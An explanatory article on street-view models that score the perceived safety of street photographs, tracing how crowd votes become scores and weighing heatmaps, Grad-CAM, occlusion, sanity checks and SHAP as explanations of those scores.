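# Explaining street-view models of perceived safety: feature attribution compared with interventional image edits

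## How models score street photographs for perceived safety

A street-view perception model takes a photograph of a street and predicts how lively, wealthy or safe people would think the place looks. For safety, the model outputs a single number, the safety score, which is higher for streets that look safer. Perceived safety here means how safe from crime and disorder a place looks to people, which is different from its crime rate or the danger of its traffic. Planners and social scientists use these models because they can score every street that a camera car has photographed, while a field survey covers only a few neighbourhoods.

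A score of 3 out of 10 gives a planner little to act on without an explanation of why the street scored low and what would raise the score. Most published explanations attribute parts of the score to parts of the photograph. A heatmap colours the regions that counted towards the score, a SHAP value is the share of the score assigned to a scene element such as trees, and a concept probe tests whether an idea such as greenery can be read from the network's internal activity. A newer approach changes one visible thing in the photograph, runs the model again and compares the two scores. Judging either kind of explanation requires knowing what the score is and how it is derived from people's clicks on pictures.

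### From clicks to scores

The standard data come from Place Pulse, an online project of the MIT Media Lab. Visitors saw two street photographs side by side and answered a question such as "Which place looks safer?" by clicking on one or calling the pair equal. *The Collaborative Image of The City* (Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo, 2013) reports that in the first version, 7,872 people cast 208,738 votes over three questions, on about 4,100 photographs of New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg.

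Choosing between two pictures is easier than giving a street a mark out of ten, but it leaves the researcher with a pile of wins and losses. The obvious score is the share of its contests that a photograph won, W. That is unfair to a photograph that happened to meet strong opponents, so Salesses and colleagues corrected for the opposition:

Q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the photographs it beat − average L of the photographs that beat it + 1)

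Here L is the share of contests that a photograph lost, and the constants scale the result to between 0 and 10. For example, a photograph might win six of ten contests, lose three and tie one. If the photographs it beat won 40% of their own contests on average, and the ones that beat it lost 30% of theirs, then Q is (10/3) × (0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 1), or about 5.7. To find out how many votes the scores need to become stable, Salesses and colleagues computed them twice from separate sets of votes and checked whether the results agreed. Their rule of thumb was 22 to 32 votes per photograph.

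Place Pulse 2.0 covered more places but collected fewer votes per image. In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) collected 1,169,078 comparisons from 81,630 online volunteers, using 110,988 Google Street View images of 56 cities in 28 countries. The safety question drew the most votes, 370,134. The other five questions asked which place looked livelier, more beautiful, wealthier, more boring or more depressing. After 33 months, each image had an average of 3.35 comparisons per question.

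That is far too few for TrueSkill, the Microsoft rating algorithm that many later projects use instead of Q. *City landscape in sight* (2026), a study of the views from apartment windows, explains that TrueSkill represents each image's true level as a bell curve and updates the curve after every comparison. Dubey and colleagues say it needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image, so most individual images in Place Pulse 2.0 have no dependable human score. Researchers hope that a network can pool the dataset's very large number of weak signals.

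### What the network learns

Dubey and colleagues skipped the scores and trained on the votes directly. They passed the two photographs of a pair through two identical copies of an image-recognition network and penalised it for disagreeing with the voter. Write f(x) for the network's score of photograph x. For every pair in which the voter preferred photograph i to photograph j, one part of the penalty is

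max(0, f(j) − f(i))²

This loss is zero when the network ranks the pair as the voter did, and otherwise it grows with the square of the gap between the two scores. Training adjusts the network until the total loss is small. The best version picked the voter's choice in 73.5% of safety comparisons not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Dubey and colleagues left out ties, which made up 13.2% of all comparisons, so that figure excludes the pairs people found hardest to separate.

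The penalty does not depend on whether the network uses the features that people relied on, so the network can use any visual pattern that correlates with winning. For example, Dubey and colleagues' failure cases include highways running through forest, which the network scored as very safe. They also found that its safety and beauty scores shared 83% of their variance across the dataset, so the network can mostly score safety using whatever makes a street look pretty.

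Other teams first turn the votes into ratings, then train a network to predict those ratings. *Do Streetscapes Still Matter for Customer Ratings of Eating and Drinking Establishments* (2025) used a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a grid of patches) fitted to TrueSkill scores. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer trained instead to tell apart two groups of Place Pulse 2.0 images, using only the top-rated 5% and the bottom-rated 5%. An image's score is the probability that the model assigns to the top group, multiplied by ten.

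*How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (Tang and Law, 2026) seems to use the same model to measure the effect of edits to street photographs, since both papers trace their scorer to a dataset called Global Streetscapes. If so, a score of 7 means a 70% probability that the image belongs with the safest-looking 5% rather than the least safe-looking 5%. The score is not a rating that people gave the street, and a half-point change does not translate directly into how much safer people would say it looks.

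Multimodal language models, which accept images along with text, now score street photographs too, either by answering Place Pulse-style questions or by matching a new image to ones that people have rated. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives their reported agreement as an R² of 0.40 to 0.45 in two study areas. It also calls the judgement that all these systems reproduce "opaque", which is fair, because a model can predict votes reasonably well without anyone knowing what in the picture led to them.

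### Whose perception a score represents

Place Pulse 2.0 drew its volunteers through media coverage and Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or urban planning. Americans made up 31.4% of the volunteers and Indians 22.4%. Dubey and colleagues did not ask for age or gender because Salesses and colleagues had found that scores from men and women, from older and younger voters, and from people inside and outside the United States agreed about as well as scores from random halves of the sample. That earlier sample was 76% male, with a median age of 28.

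Quintana and colleagues built a survey called SPECS (Street Perception Evaluation Considering Socioeconomics). It has 1,000 participants, 200 each from Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States, and 400 daytime photographs of Santiago, Amsterdam, Abuja, Singapore and San Francisco. Every participant judged 50 pairs of photographs, five for each of ten indicators. Six indicators repeat the questions of Place Pulse 2.0. For the four new ones, participants chose which place they would rather live near, and which looked better for walking, better for cycling, and greener. Participants also gave their age, gender, income, education and ethnicity, and filled in a short personality questionnaire.

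Of the ten indicators, "safe" showed the most differences between demographic groups within a country. In the American sample, people in the lowest income bracket gave different safety scores from everyone else, and so did people with a bachelor's degree and people with a postgraduate degree. More and less conscientious Americans also differed. Men and women differed on safety when Quintana and colleagues pooled all five countries. In Chile and Singapore, no demographic trait made a significant difference on any indicator.

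I̶t̶ would be easy to make too much of this.

Five traits, ten indicators and six pools of raters (each country, and everyone together) allow up to 300 tests. If the researchers had run them all, chance alone would produce about 15 differences at the paper's threshold of p < 0.05. Some groups were too small to test, so the real number of tests is lower, but the eight differences they report are still not many. The averages are also hard to compare. Whenever one photograph wins, another loses, so a group's average Q score lands near the middle of the scale almost regardless of taste, and it drops when people click "Both are the same to me". Two groups' averages could therefore differ because one group called more ties. Salesses and colleagues had asked whether groups *rank* the photographs alike, which is a different question, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to.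 Gender may still matter, since Quintana and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which women and men judged safety differently.

SPECS also compared its participants' ratings with the scores of a vision transformer trained on Place Pulse 2.0. The model's median score was 15% above the human median for safety and 71% above it for liveliness. Quintana and colleagues interpret this as bias and recommend retraining such models on local data. The gap could also come from the choice of images because, as they note, Q scores hold only within the pool of ratings that produced them. The SPECS photographs come mainly from city centres, and the researchers screened out highways and deserted roads, whereas Place Pulse 2.0 sampled whole cities on a uniform grid. A city-centre street probably looks livelier than the average Place Pulse image. A model that had learned Place Pulse perfectly would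 then score the SPECS images above the middle of the scale, while scores from participants who saw only SPECS images would average near the middle.

Having several people rate the same image gives better evidence that one score can't represent everyone. In *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze*, Che, Schindler and colleagues (2026) had 96 people rate 2,248 Place Pulse images, with five people rating each image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.504 for wealth, 0.370 for safety and 0.170 for boredom.

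People may disagree about which places look safe partly because they interpret the word differently. SPECS followed common practice and left "safe" undefined, and Quintana and colleagues concede that some participants may have had criminals in mind and others vehicles. Tang and Law interpret it as safety from crime and disorder, but participants were asked only which place looked safer. If repainting a crosswalk in an image raises its safety score, this ambiguity makes it unclear whether the street looks safer from traffic or from crime.

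Mushkani (2026) argues in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* that researchers should publish such disagreement alongside a model's accuracy. If they combine everyone's labels into a single "ground truth", the accuracy depends on who did the labelling. In Mushkani's test, with 100 Montreal street scenes and 12 participants from community organisations, models tended to agree with people most on the questions where people agreed with each other.

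It is even harder to tell whose perceptions a language model's ratings reflect, because nobody recruited a group of raters for it. Bollen, Higton Durrant and Sands (2025), in *Nationally representative, locally misaligned*, compared generative models' ratings of street photographs from Detroit with two surveys, one of a nationally representative sample and one of Detroit residents. The models' ratings matched the national averages well but the residents' ratings poorly. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose safety ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the national sample's and at roughly 0.6 with the residents'. For disorder, its correlation with the residents' ratings was 0.16. Telling the model to answer as a Detroit resident hardly changed these figures. Much stronger models have come out since and may do better, but the study gives no reason to assume so, since a later GPT model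 did worse than GPT-4o.

Researchers still apply scores from one population to another. *Influencing factors of urban safety perception*, a study of Nanchang, China, ran a model trained on Place Pulse 2.0 on images from inside the city's Third Ring Road and used the output as its measure of perceived safety. At best, those scores estimate how the Place Pulse volunteers would have judged the images.

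### Four questions about a street with few trees

Suppose the model gives a low safety score to a street with few trees. A planner who asks whether the lack of trees is the reason could mean any of four things.

1. Which inputs is the score associated with? That is, do streets with few trees generally get low scores?
2. What would the model output if someone added trees to this photograph?
3. What would people say of the photograph with the added trees?
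4. What would residents feel if the city planted trees on the street?

Anyone with a set of scored photographs can check whether treeless streets generally score low. That would be a correlation, which means that two things tend to vary together. But leafy streets may also have wider pavements, better-kept houses and fewer shuttered shops, and any of these could affect the score instead. Each is a possible confound, something that varies with the feature of interest and could produce the effect credited to it. In *Understanding Urban Perception with Visual Data*, Ito, Kang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 393 papers on how people perceive cities from images. They found that most of the earlier work runs regressions without removing possible confounds, and they call for causal studies instead.

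The usual way to avoid a confound is an intervention, which sets one feature to a chosen value and holds the rest fixed, rather than observing cases where that feature happens to differ. Adding trees to the photograph while leaving the pavement and houses alone is an intervention on the model's input. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows the same place with something changed. If x is the original and x′ the edited version, the score shift is f(x′) − f(x). Interventions on a model are easy to run because the same network can score both versions. But if an image editor also brightens the sky when it adds the trees, it reintroduces a confound, and the score shift can't be attributed to the trees alone.

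Even a perfect edit shows only how the model responds. The network that scored forest highways as very safe might well raise its score for any added greenery, including a dense hedge beside a dark footpath that would make people uneasy. Testing whether an edit makes a street look safer to people requires showing them the edited photograph, and a later section covers experiments that did this with altered scenes. Photographs also have limits. Salesses and colleagues treat their images as a proxy for the actual places, since pictures carry no sound or smell, and nearly everyone who votes on a street-view image doesn't know the street. Residents know who hangs around there after dark. If trees were planted, residents would also live with saplings for some years before the street looked like the edited picture.

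Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it looks. A heatmap that highlights graffiti looks right because people expect graffiti to matter, but it may still misdescribe the network. An explanation that attributes the forest highway's high score to its greenery could be faithful, and it would be useful because it exposes a flaw in the model. Faithfulness doesn't establish whether people respond to the same features, and testing that requires data from people.

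Tang and Law argue for editing images by criticizing the other methods. They write that heatmaps, SHAP values and concept probes are "largely correlational" because they pick out features associated with a score without testing whether changing those features would change perceived safety. This claim needs testing, and it may not hold equally for all three methods, which work quite differently. It also conflates two of the four questions, since perceived safety is about people's perceptions, but Tang and Law measure the model's score after each edit. They leave human comparisons to future work and say that their method is not "causal identification". The following sections place each method, including theirs, by which of the four questions it can answer.

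## Heatmaps of the image regions behind a score

Researchers compute heatmaps in several ways, which can produce very different heatmaps for the same photograph and network. To compare them, suppose a network gives a safety score of 5.0 to a photograph of a street with a tree on the left, a parked car in the middle, a graffiti-covered wall on the right and power cables overhead.

### Three ways to compute a heatmap

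A gradient map measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. If one pixel became very slightly brighter while every other pixel stayed the same, the score would rise or fall by some tiny amount, and the gradient is the rate of that change. With f(x) as the score, as before, and xᵢ as the value of pixel i, the map is

Gᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A computer gets these values for all pixels at once by running the network's calculation backwards, as it does in training. The absolute-value bars remove the sign, so pixels that would raise the score look the same as pixels that would lower it. On the imagined street, the map would probably show scattered bright dots, denser along the branches, the cables and the outline of the car than in the open sky. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows why edges stand out in a very simple network. The gradient at a pixel depends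 on which nearby units are active, and the pattern of active units stays the same across a uniform surface but changes at an edge.

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The later layers of an image network contain feature maps, which are small grids (often 7 by 7) that record where in the photograph some learned pattern occurs. Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the strength of pattern k at grid position (i, j). Grad-CAM first gives each pattern a weight, the average gradient of the score over all Z positions in the grid:

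αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph:

Mᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose one pattern responds to foliage with a weight of 0.5, and another responds to graffiti with a weight of −0.4. A cell with foliage of strength 2 gets 1.0, and a cell with graffiti of strength 2 gets −0.8, which is set to 0. The map would show a blurred patch over the tree and nothing over the wall, even though the wall lowers the score. The wall would appear only if a researcher computed the map for −f or for the probability of an "unsafe" category. The cables would be hard to make out in either map because each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

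An occlusion map needs no access to the inside of the network. A program slides a grey square across the photograph, runs the network at each position and records how far the score drops:

Oᵣ = f(x) − f(x with region r covered)

If covering the tree lowers the score from 5.0 to 4.4, the tree's region gets 0.6. If covering the wall raises the score from 5.0 to 5.3, the wall gets −0.3. Occlusion thus preserves the sign of each region's effect, but it requires another run of the network for every position covered. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured an average of 11 seconds per image for occlusion and 0.027 seconds for Grad-CAM. At those speeds, mapping all 110,988 photographs in Place Pulse 2.0 would take about two weeks with occlusion and under an hour with Grad-CAM.

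### Heatmaps of safety models

Studies of perceived safety have mostly used Grad-CAM and related methods. In *Explainability of Deep Learning Models for Urban Space Perception*, Sangers, van Gemert and van Cranenburgh (2022) trained ResNet50 and DeiT on Place Pulse 2.0. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its patterns from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and DeiT is a vision transformer. For each network, one person recorded which objects the Grad-CAM maps highlighted in the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images.

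For the convolutional network, the maps highlighted trees in 30 of the 50 safest-scoring images, and cables in 21 and roofs in 17 of the 50 least safe. The transformer's list for the least safe images did not include cables, but it included tunnel roofs in 16 images. Both networks learned from the same votes, so at least one of these lists must reflect the network more than the voters.

The transformer's maps highlighted trees in 41 of the 50 safest-scoring images, but trees were also the most common highlight in the least safe images, with 18. These counts alone don't show that trees make a street look safe, because Sangers and colleagues don't report how many images contained a tree. If 45 of the safest images and 20 of the least safe had trees, then in both groups the maps highlighted trees in about 90% of the images that contained them. Sangers and colleagues do warn that this kind of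 count favors common objects.

They chose Grad-CAM over three other methods because its highlights overlapped best with objects. This makes the maps easier to annotate, but it favors explanations that look sensible. If a network relied on scattered patches of texture, a faithful map would match no object.

In *What Makes a Place Feel Safe?* (2024), Moreno-Vera, Brandoli and Poco replaced the human annotator with a program. They built a transformer that sorts Place Pulse 2.0 images into safe and not safe, with 75.7% accuracy, and used a second network to outline every object in each image. They then measured the overlap between each outlined object and the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They counted overlaps as positive in safe images and negative in unsafe ones, and averaged them over 108,820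 images. The average was positive for trees, pavements, plants, fences and buildings, and negative for walls, dirt and rubbish bins.

The measure favours big objects. Suppose the highlighted region covers 30% of a photograph and a bin that covers 1% lies entirely inside it. The overlap is 1/30, or about 0.03, even if the bin alone caused the low score. A tree that covers 30% and lies half inside the region gets 15/45, or 0.33. The averages also mix how strongly the network relies on an element with how often the element appears in safe images. Moreno-Vera and colleagues concede that prevalence may partly explain their results. They also computed each map for the image's correct category rather than the one the network predicted, so whenever the network was wrong, the map shows support for a category it did not predict.

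Neither study compared its maps with human behaviour. For *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 127 passers-by in Helsingborg, Sweden, to judge ten pairs of street photographs each, drawn from a set of 300, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They then computed seven kinds of class activation map (the family that includes Grad-CAM) for a network trained on the votes of Stockholm residents, and compared these with the gaze maps.

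XGradCAM and EigenCAM came closest to human gaze, and Kang and colleagues suggest that these two may therefore be more trustworthy. But no method matched gaze closely. On a measure of whether gaze and heatmap emphasised the same kinds of object, where 1 would be a perfect match, scores ranged from 0.0100 to 0.0161. Scores this low would mean that gaze and heatmap had almost no objects in common, which seems inconsistent with the paper's own examples, where both often fall on the same vehicles. The examples are easier to interpret than the scores. In several, EigenCAM highlighted a whole group of vehicles while people looked at one or two. In two others, people looked at the texture of façades while the heatmap covered the path.

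Resemblance to gaze also doesn't show whether a heatmap is faithful to the network. A network may rely on regions that people ignore, and a faithful map would then differ from a gaze map. EigenCAM illustrates the problem because it extracts the main pattern of variation from the network's feature maps without using the safety score. It would produce the same heatmap if those feature maps fed a score for boredom. Gaze is an imperfect guide to people's reasons too. The Helsingborg participants rarely looked at the sky, but a person can notice that a street is gloomy without looking directly at the sky.

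### The sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They had noticed that some heatmaps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back towards the input, and recomputed the heatmap at each of 17 steps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that explains what the trained network learned should change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces much crisper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided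 backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Randomising the network scrambled the positive and negative values in these heatmaps almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. The heatmaps still looked like explanations because the photograph itself was visible in them.

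In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the digit's shape had informed the answer. For street photographs, the equivalent would be to replace the Place Pulse clicks with random choices and retrain the network. If the new heatmaps still fell on trees and graffiti, they would be showing what is conspicuous in a street rather than what makes it look safe. Moreno-Vera and colleagues cite the sanity checks among their reasons for choosing Grad-CAM, but neither they nor Sangers and colleagues report running either test on their own networks.

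Several researchers then questioned the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds them. In a picture of one digit on a black background, any reasonable map highlights the digit, whether the network is trained or random. They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, while maps for untrained networks covered both halves. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test as well as the plain gradient did.

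Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise passes the test. A map does well on the test by differing from the version made before the weights were randomised, and two maps of unrelated noise differ about as much as possible. They also showed that randomising a layer may leave much of a network's behaviour intact, especially if the network has connections that carry signals around the layer. In that case, a faithful map should change little. When Binder and colleagues covered up the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the sanity checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how the weights are randomised.

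These points don't justify using a map that ignores the network's weights, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, but they do make passing the test less impressive. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified gradient × input method whose maps lose the outline of the digit in the test, as they should. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes in the maps of a transformer designed to be interpretable. Both results rule out the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found, but a noisy method could pass in the same way.

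### Tests on newer networks

The original checks used older networks, but most recent safety models are transformers. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 heatmap methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs in which the outline of the main object was known. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box around the object 98% of the time for ResNet-50 and 93% for a standard vision transformer. For EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less computation, it was 55%, below the 61% expected from a random point. The box also includes some background, so the object's exact outline is a stricter test. The share of Grad-CAM's brightness that fell within the outline was 58% for ResNet-50, 56% for the standard transformer and 27% for EfficientViT-B2, compared with 18% for a random map.

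These results are mildly reassuring for Sangers and colleagues, who used ResNet50 and a model closely related to the standard vision transformer. They are less reassuring for anyone who picks a method because it worked on another network, since the average correlation between the networks' rankings of methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers can't repeat this test for perceived safety because street photographs have no outline around the part that looks safe.

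A test of faithfulness would transfer better, but the standard one hardly worked. It blanks out random sets of pixels and checks whether the model's output changes most when the heatmap rated those pixels as important. The average correlations for all 13 methods lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and Nishankar and colleagues could not distinguish the methods statistically. They limit this conclusion to the settings they used. Each set contained 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so the outputs may have barely changed.

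Blanking out more of the image gives a clearer signal. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and removes them one at a time, once from the least important to the most and once in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two curves of the network's output, which would be about zero if the ranking were uninformative. On a standard set of object photographs, the paper's new method scored 0.38 and the weakest competitor 0.27. Heatmaps can therefore rank regions roughly by how much their removal affects the network. However, as Binder and colleagues point out for tests of this kind, the network is soon processing images unlike any real photograph.

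*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is harder to spot. Some methods divide the network's output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the output. When the researchers applied an existing method of this kind to five newer networks, the total either shrank to zero or grew to several times the output as the method worked back to the pixels. The maps still picked out the object, so the usual localisation tests did not reveal the error. *HiLRP* offers a fix for many kinds of transformer, but its tests, like the others here, used general image models rather than models that score safety.

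### What a heatmap leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows where the model is responding but not what change to make there. If it highlights a wall, the city could repaint the wall, scrub off the graffiti, put in windows or knock it down, and each would move the score by a different amount. Many heatmaps also don't show whether a region raises or lowers the score, which is how trees could top Sangers and colleagues' counts for both the safest and the least safe images.

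Showing whether a region raises or lowers the score is the easier problem. Occlusion maps already have signs, and the method in *What Helps—and What Hurts* marks both regions that raise the output and those that lower it. A signed map would show a planner that the wall lowers the score, but not what to do about it. A counterfactual image shows a particular change. A later section describes a user study that compared such images with Grad-CAM.

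The effect of a missing tree is even harder to show in a heatmap. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out that standard heatmaps can highlight only what is in the picture, although networks also respond to what is absent. Their example is a network that recognises an Irish setter partly because the photograph lacks the snout of another breed. They say a unit in the network "encodes the absence" of something if adding that thing to the image would lower the unit's activity. By this definition, a safety score could encode the absence of graffiti. A clean wall would then raise the score, but the heatmap would have no graffiti pixels to highlight.

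Adding a tree to the treeless street would have the opposite effect and raise the score, but the heatmap is just as blank. Grad-CAM multiplies the strength of the foliage pattern by its weight αₖ. In a photograph without foliage, that strength is about zero everywhere, so the product is too, however large the weight is. An occlusion map can cover the bare pavement with a grey square, but that doesn't test the effect of adding a tree. Moreno-Vera and colleagues write that the absence of some common elements is linked to streets looking unsafe, yet their overlap scores measure only elements that are present.

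Hesse and colleagues recommend studying something missing from an image by computing heatmaps on other images that contain it. For the safety model, this would mean checking how trees contribute to the scores of streets that have them. The result might be useful, but it might not apply to a street without trees, because a tree that makes a wide avenue look safer could make a narrow lane look darker.

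### Are heatmaps correlational?

An occlusion map is made by covering part of a photograph, running the network again and subtracting one score from the other. This is an intervention on the model's input, just as editing out a tree is. A gradient measures the change in score per unit of change in the input, as that change approaches zero. Hesse and colleagues accordingly treat a gradient map as a simplified causal model of the network, in which each pixel has a linear effect on the output. Tang and Law's description of heatmaps as "largely correlational" is therefore mostly wrong about how they are computed.

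The trouble is that these are not changes anyone could make to a street. The straight-line model predicts the score after a change δ as

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

and this is reliable only when δ is very small. Planting a tree changes thousands of pixels by a lot. Occlusion makes a big change, but it replaces the tree with a grey square, and a network that has only ever processed street photographs may respond to the square as if it were a blank wall. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches instead of grey ones to reduce this problem. Occlusion can also understate things that occur many times. In an avenue of ten trees, covering one may hardly affect the score, though felling all ten would.

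Grad-CAM is harder to classify. Its gradients measure effects inside the network, but it averages them and multiplies the averages by the strength of each pattern. The result doesn't equal the effect of any particular change.

Urban researchers often go on to collect heatmaps from many images and count the objects in them, and "correlational" does describe that step. Sangers and colleagues acknowledge that it yields associations, not causes. They imagine that birds make a place look wealthy to people but are too small for the network to detect. If the birds avoid open spaces, the network will learn to give open spaces lower scores, and a city that builds on them in response will not be acting on the cause.

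### What heatmaps are good for

Heatmaps are probably most useful for finding faults. The espresso experiment supports this use, since its maps fell on the part of the image that decided the answer. Street-view photographs contain watermarks, blurred faces and seams where the software joined several shots, and a network could learn to use any of these artefacts if it correlated with winning votes. If heatmaps highlighted the watermark in one photograph after another, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the network relied on it. The researcher could then cover the watermark with a grey square and see whether the score changed. This is a fair test because the watermark was never part of the street, so nothing realistic has to replace it.

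A clean heatmap is weaker evidence that a network has no such fault. Sangers and colleagues cite work by Viering and others, who altered networks so that Grad-CAM produced whatever heatmap they wanted while the networks stayed just as accurate. The alteration was deliberate, but it shows that an accurate network can still produce a misleading heatmap.

Researchers can also use heatmaps to decide what to test. Earlier studies of street images often started from a fixed list of objects, and Sangers and colleagues found power cables, window blinds and corrugated sheets partly because their annotator had no list. It is still unknown whether cables lower the convolutional network's score. To find out, researchers would need to erase the cables from the photographs and score the streets again.

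## SHAP values for trees, sky, walls and other scene elements

Many urban studies measure how much of each photograph is tree, sky, wall or road, and then use SHAP values to divide the predicted safety score among those elements. The result is a signed list of named elements, such as trees +0.3 and walls −0.2, which looks much more like advice to a planner than a heatmap does. A heatmap has no labels, so someone has to look at each bright patch and decide what it shows.

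### From photographs to pixel shares

A segmentation network labels every pixel of the photograph with a category such as "tree" or "building", and a program counts the labels. In a photograph h pixels high and w pixels wide, the share of element m is

Pₘ = (number of pixels labelled m) / (h × w)

The researcher then fits a second model, called the share model, to predict safety from these shares alone, and uses SHAP to divide each of its predictions among the elements.

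The share model works from a table with one row per photograph and one column per element, so it has no information about where anything is. A tree that shades the pavement and a tree that hides a doorway count the same if they cover the same number of pixels. Graffiti usually has no column. If graffiti mostly appears on walls and makes people uneasy, the fitted model and its SHAP values will attribute the effect of graffiti to walls.

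SHAP values computed this way explain the share model, not the image network that scores photographs from their pixels. Some studies have no image network, because they predict people's ratings directly from the shares. Others run regressions on an image network's scores. Ceccato, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Place Safe?*, trained a network on 23,710 choices by Stockholm residents, scored images from across the city and averaged the scores over 419 small areas. Their regression on planning style, income, crime and other area characteristics explained 26% of the variation in those averages. They segmented the images to describe the areas, but did not use SHAP. The network's typical error against the human scores was about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 9, roughly as much as its own scores varied across the city. An explanation of that regression is therefore weak evidence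 of how the network scores images, and even weaker evidence of how residents judge safety.

### The Quezon City regressions

In *Modeling Perceived Street Safety from Street View Imagery*, Mendoza, Satera and Vergara (2026) used the whole pipeline with human ratings as the target. They asked 266 Filipinos to compare pairs drawn from 320 street-view images of Quezon City, then converted the choices into Q scores with the formula of Salesses and colleagues. The segmentation network PSPNet estimated the share of each image taken up by 28 elements, including sky, trees, roads, bins and motorbikes. PSPNet labels about 80% of pixels correctly on a standard benchmark, and the researchers checked its output for Quezon City by eye. They asked participants to judge road safety and ignore crime, but the method would be the same for perceived safety.

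Of the seven kinds of model tried, multiple linear regression, which gives each element a fixed coefficient, did best on the local ratings. Its R², the proportion of the variation in scores that its predictions account for, was 0.548, compared with only 0.125 for the same kind of regression on Place Pulse 2.0.

Mendoza and colleagues credit this gap to the shared experience of local raters, but noise could also explain it. Every Quezon City image took part in at least 200 comparisons, while a Place Pulse image needed only five to be included, far fewer than Salesses and colleagues recommended. Many Place Pulse scores therefore partly reflect chance, which no model can predict from pixel shares.

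In the SHAP results, trees, pavements and roads raised the predicted score, while vehicles, walls and dense buildings lowered it. Mendoza and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for men, women, drivers and non-drivers. Vehicles had more influence in the women's regression, and they conclude that traffic calming and pedestrian buffers are especially important for women. A regression with 256 training images is weak evidence for that conclusion. The directions of these effects may also differ elsewhere. In Stockholm, the planning category with the most road in its images had the lowest average score, although residents there were judging safety in general.

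### What SHAP computes

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction for one photograph and the average prediction.

Imagine revealing a photograph's features one at a time and noting how the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Write F for the set of all p features and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The SHAP value of feature j is

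φⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{j} of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions: the values add up to the gap, a missing feature has a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution increases or stays the same. The proof doesn't determine how to compute v(S), and much of the argument about SHAP concerns that choice.

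For a linear model the formula collapses. Let the prediction be b + Σ βⱼxⱼ, where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and let μⱼ be that feature's average. If the features are independent, an unknown feature contributes βⱼμⱼ on average, and revealing it replaces this with βⱼxⱼ. The step is the same in every order, so

φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

For example, suppose trees have a coefficient of 2 and cover 20% of the average photograph. A street with 35% trees has a SHAP value of 2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = +0.3 for trees. A treeless street gets −0.4, so SHAP can assign a value to the absence of trees, which Grad-CAM can't. A street with exactly 20% trees gets zero, however large the coefficient.

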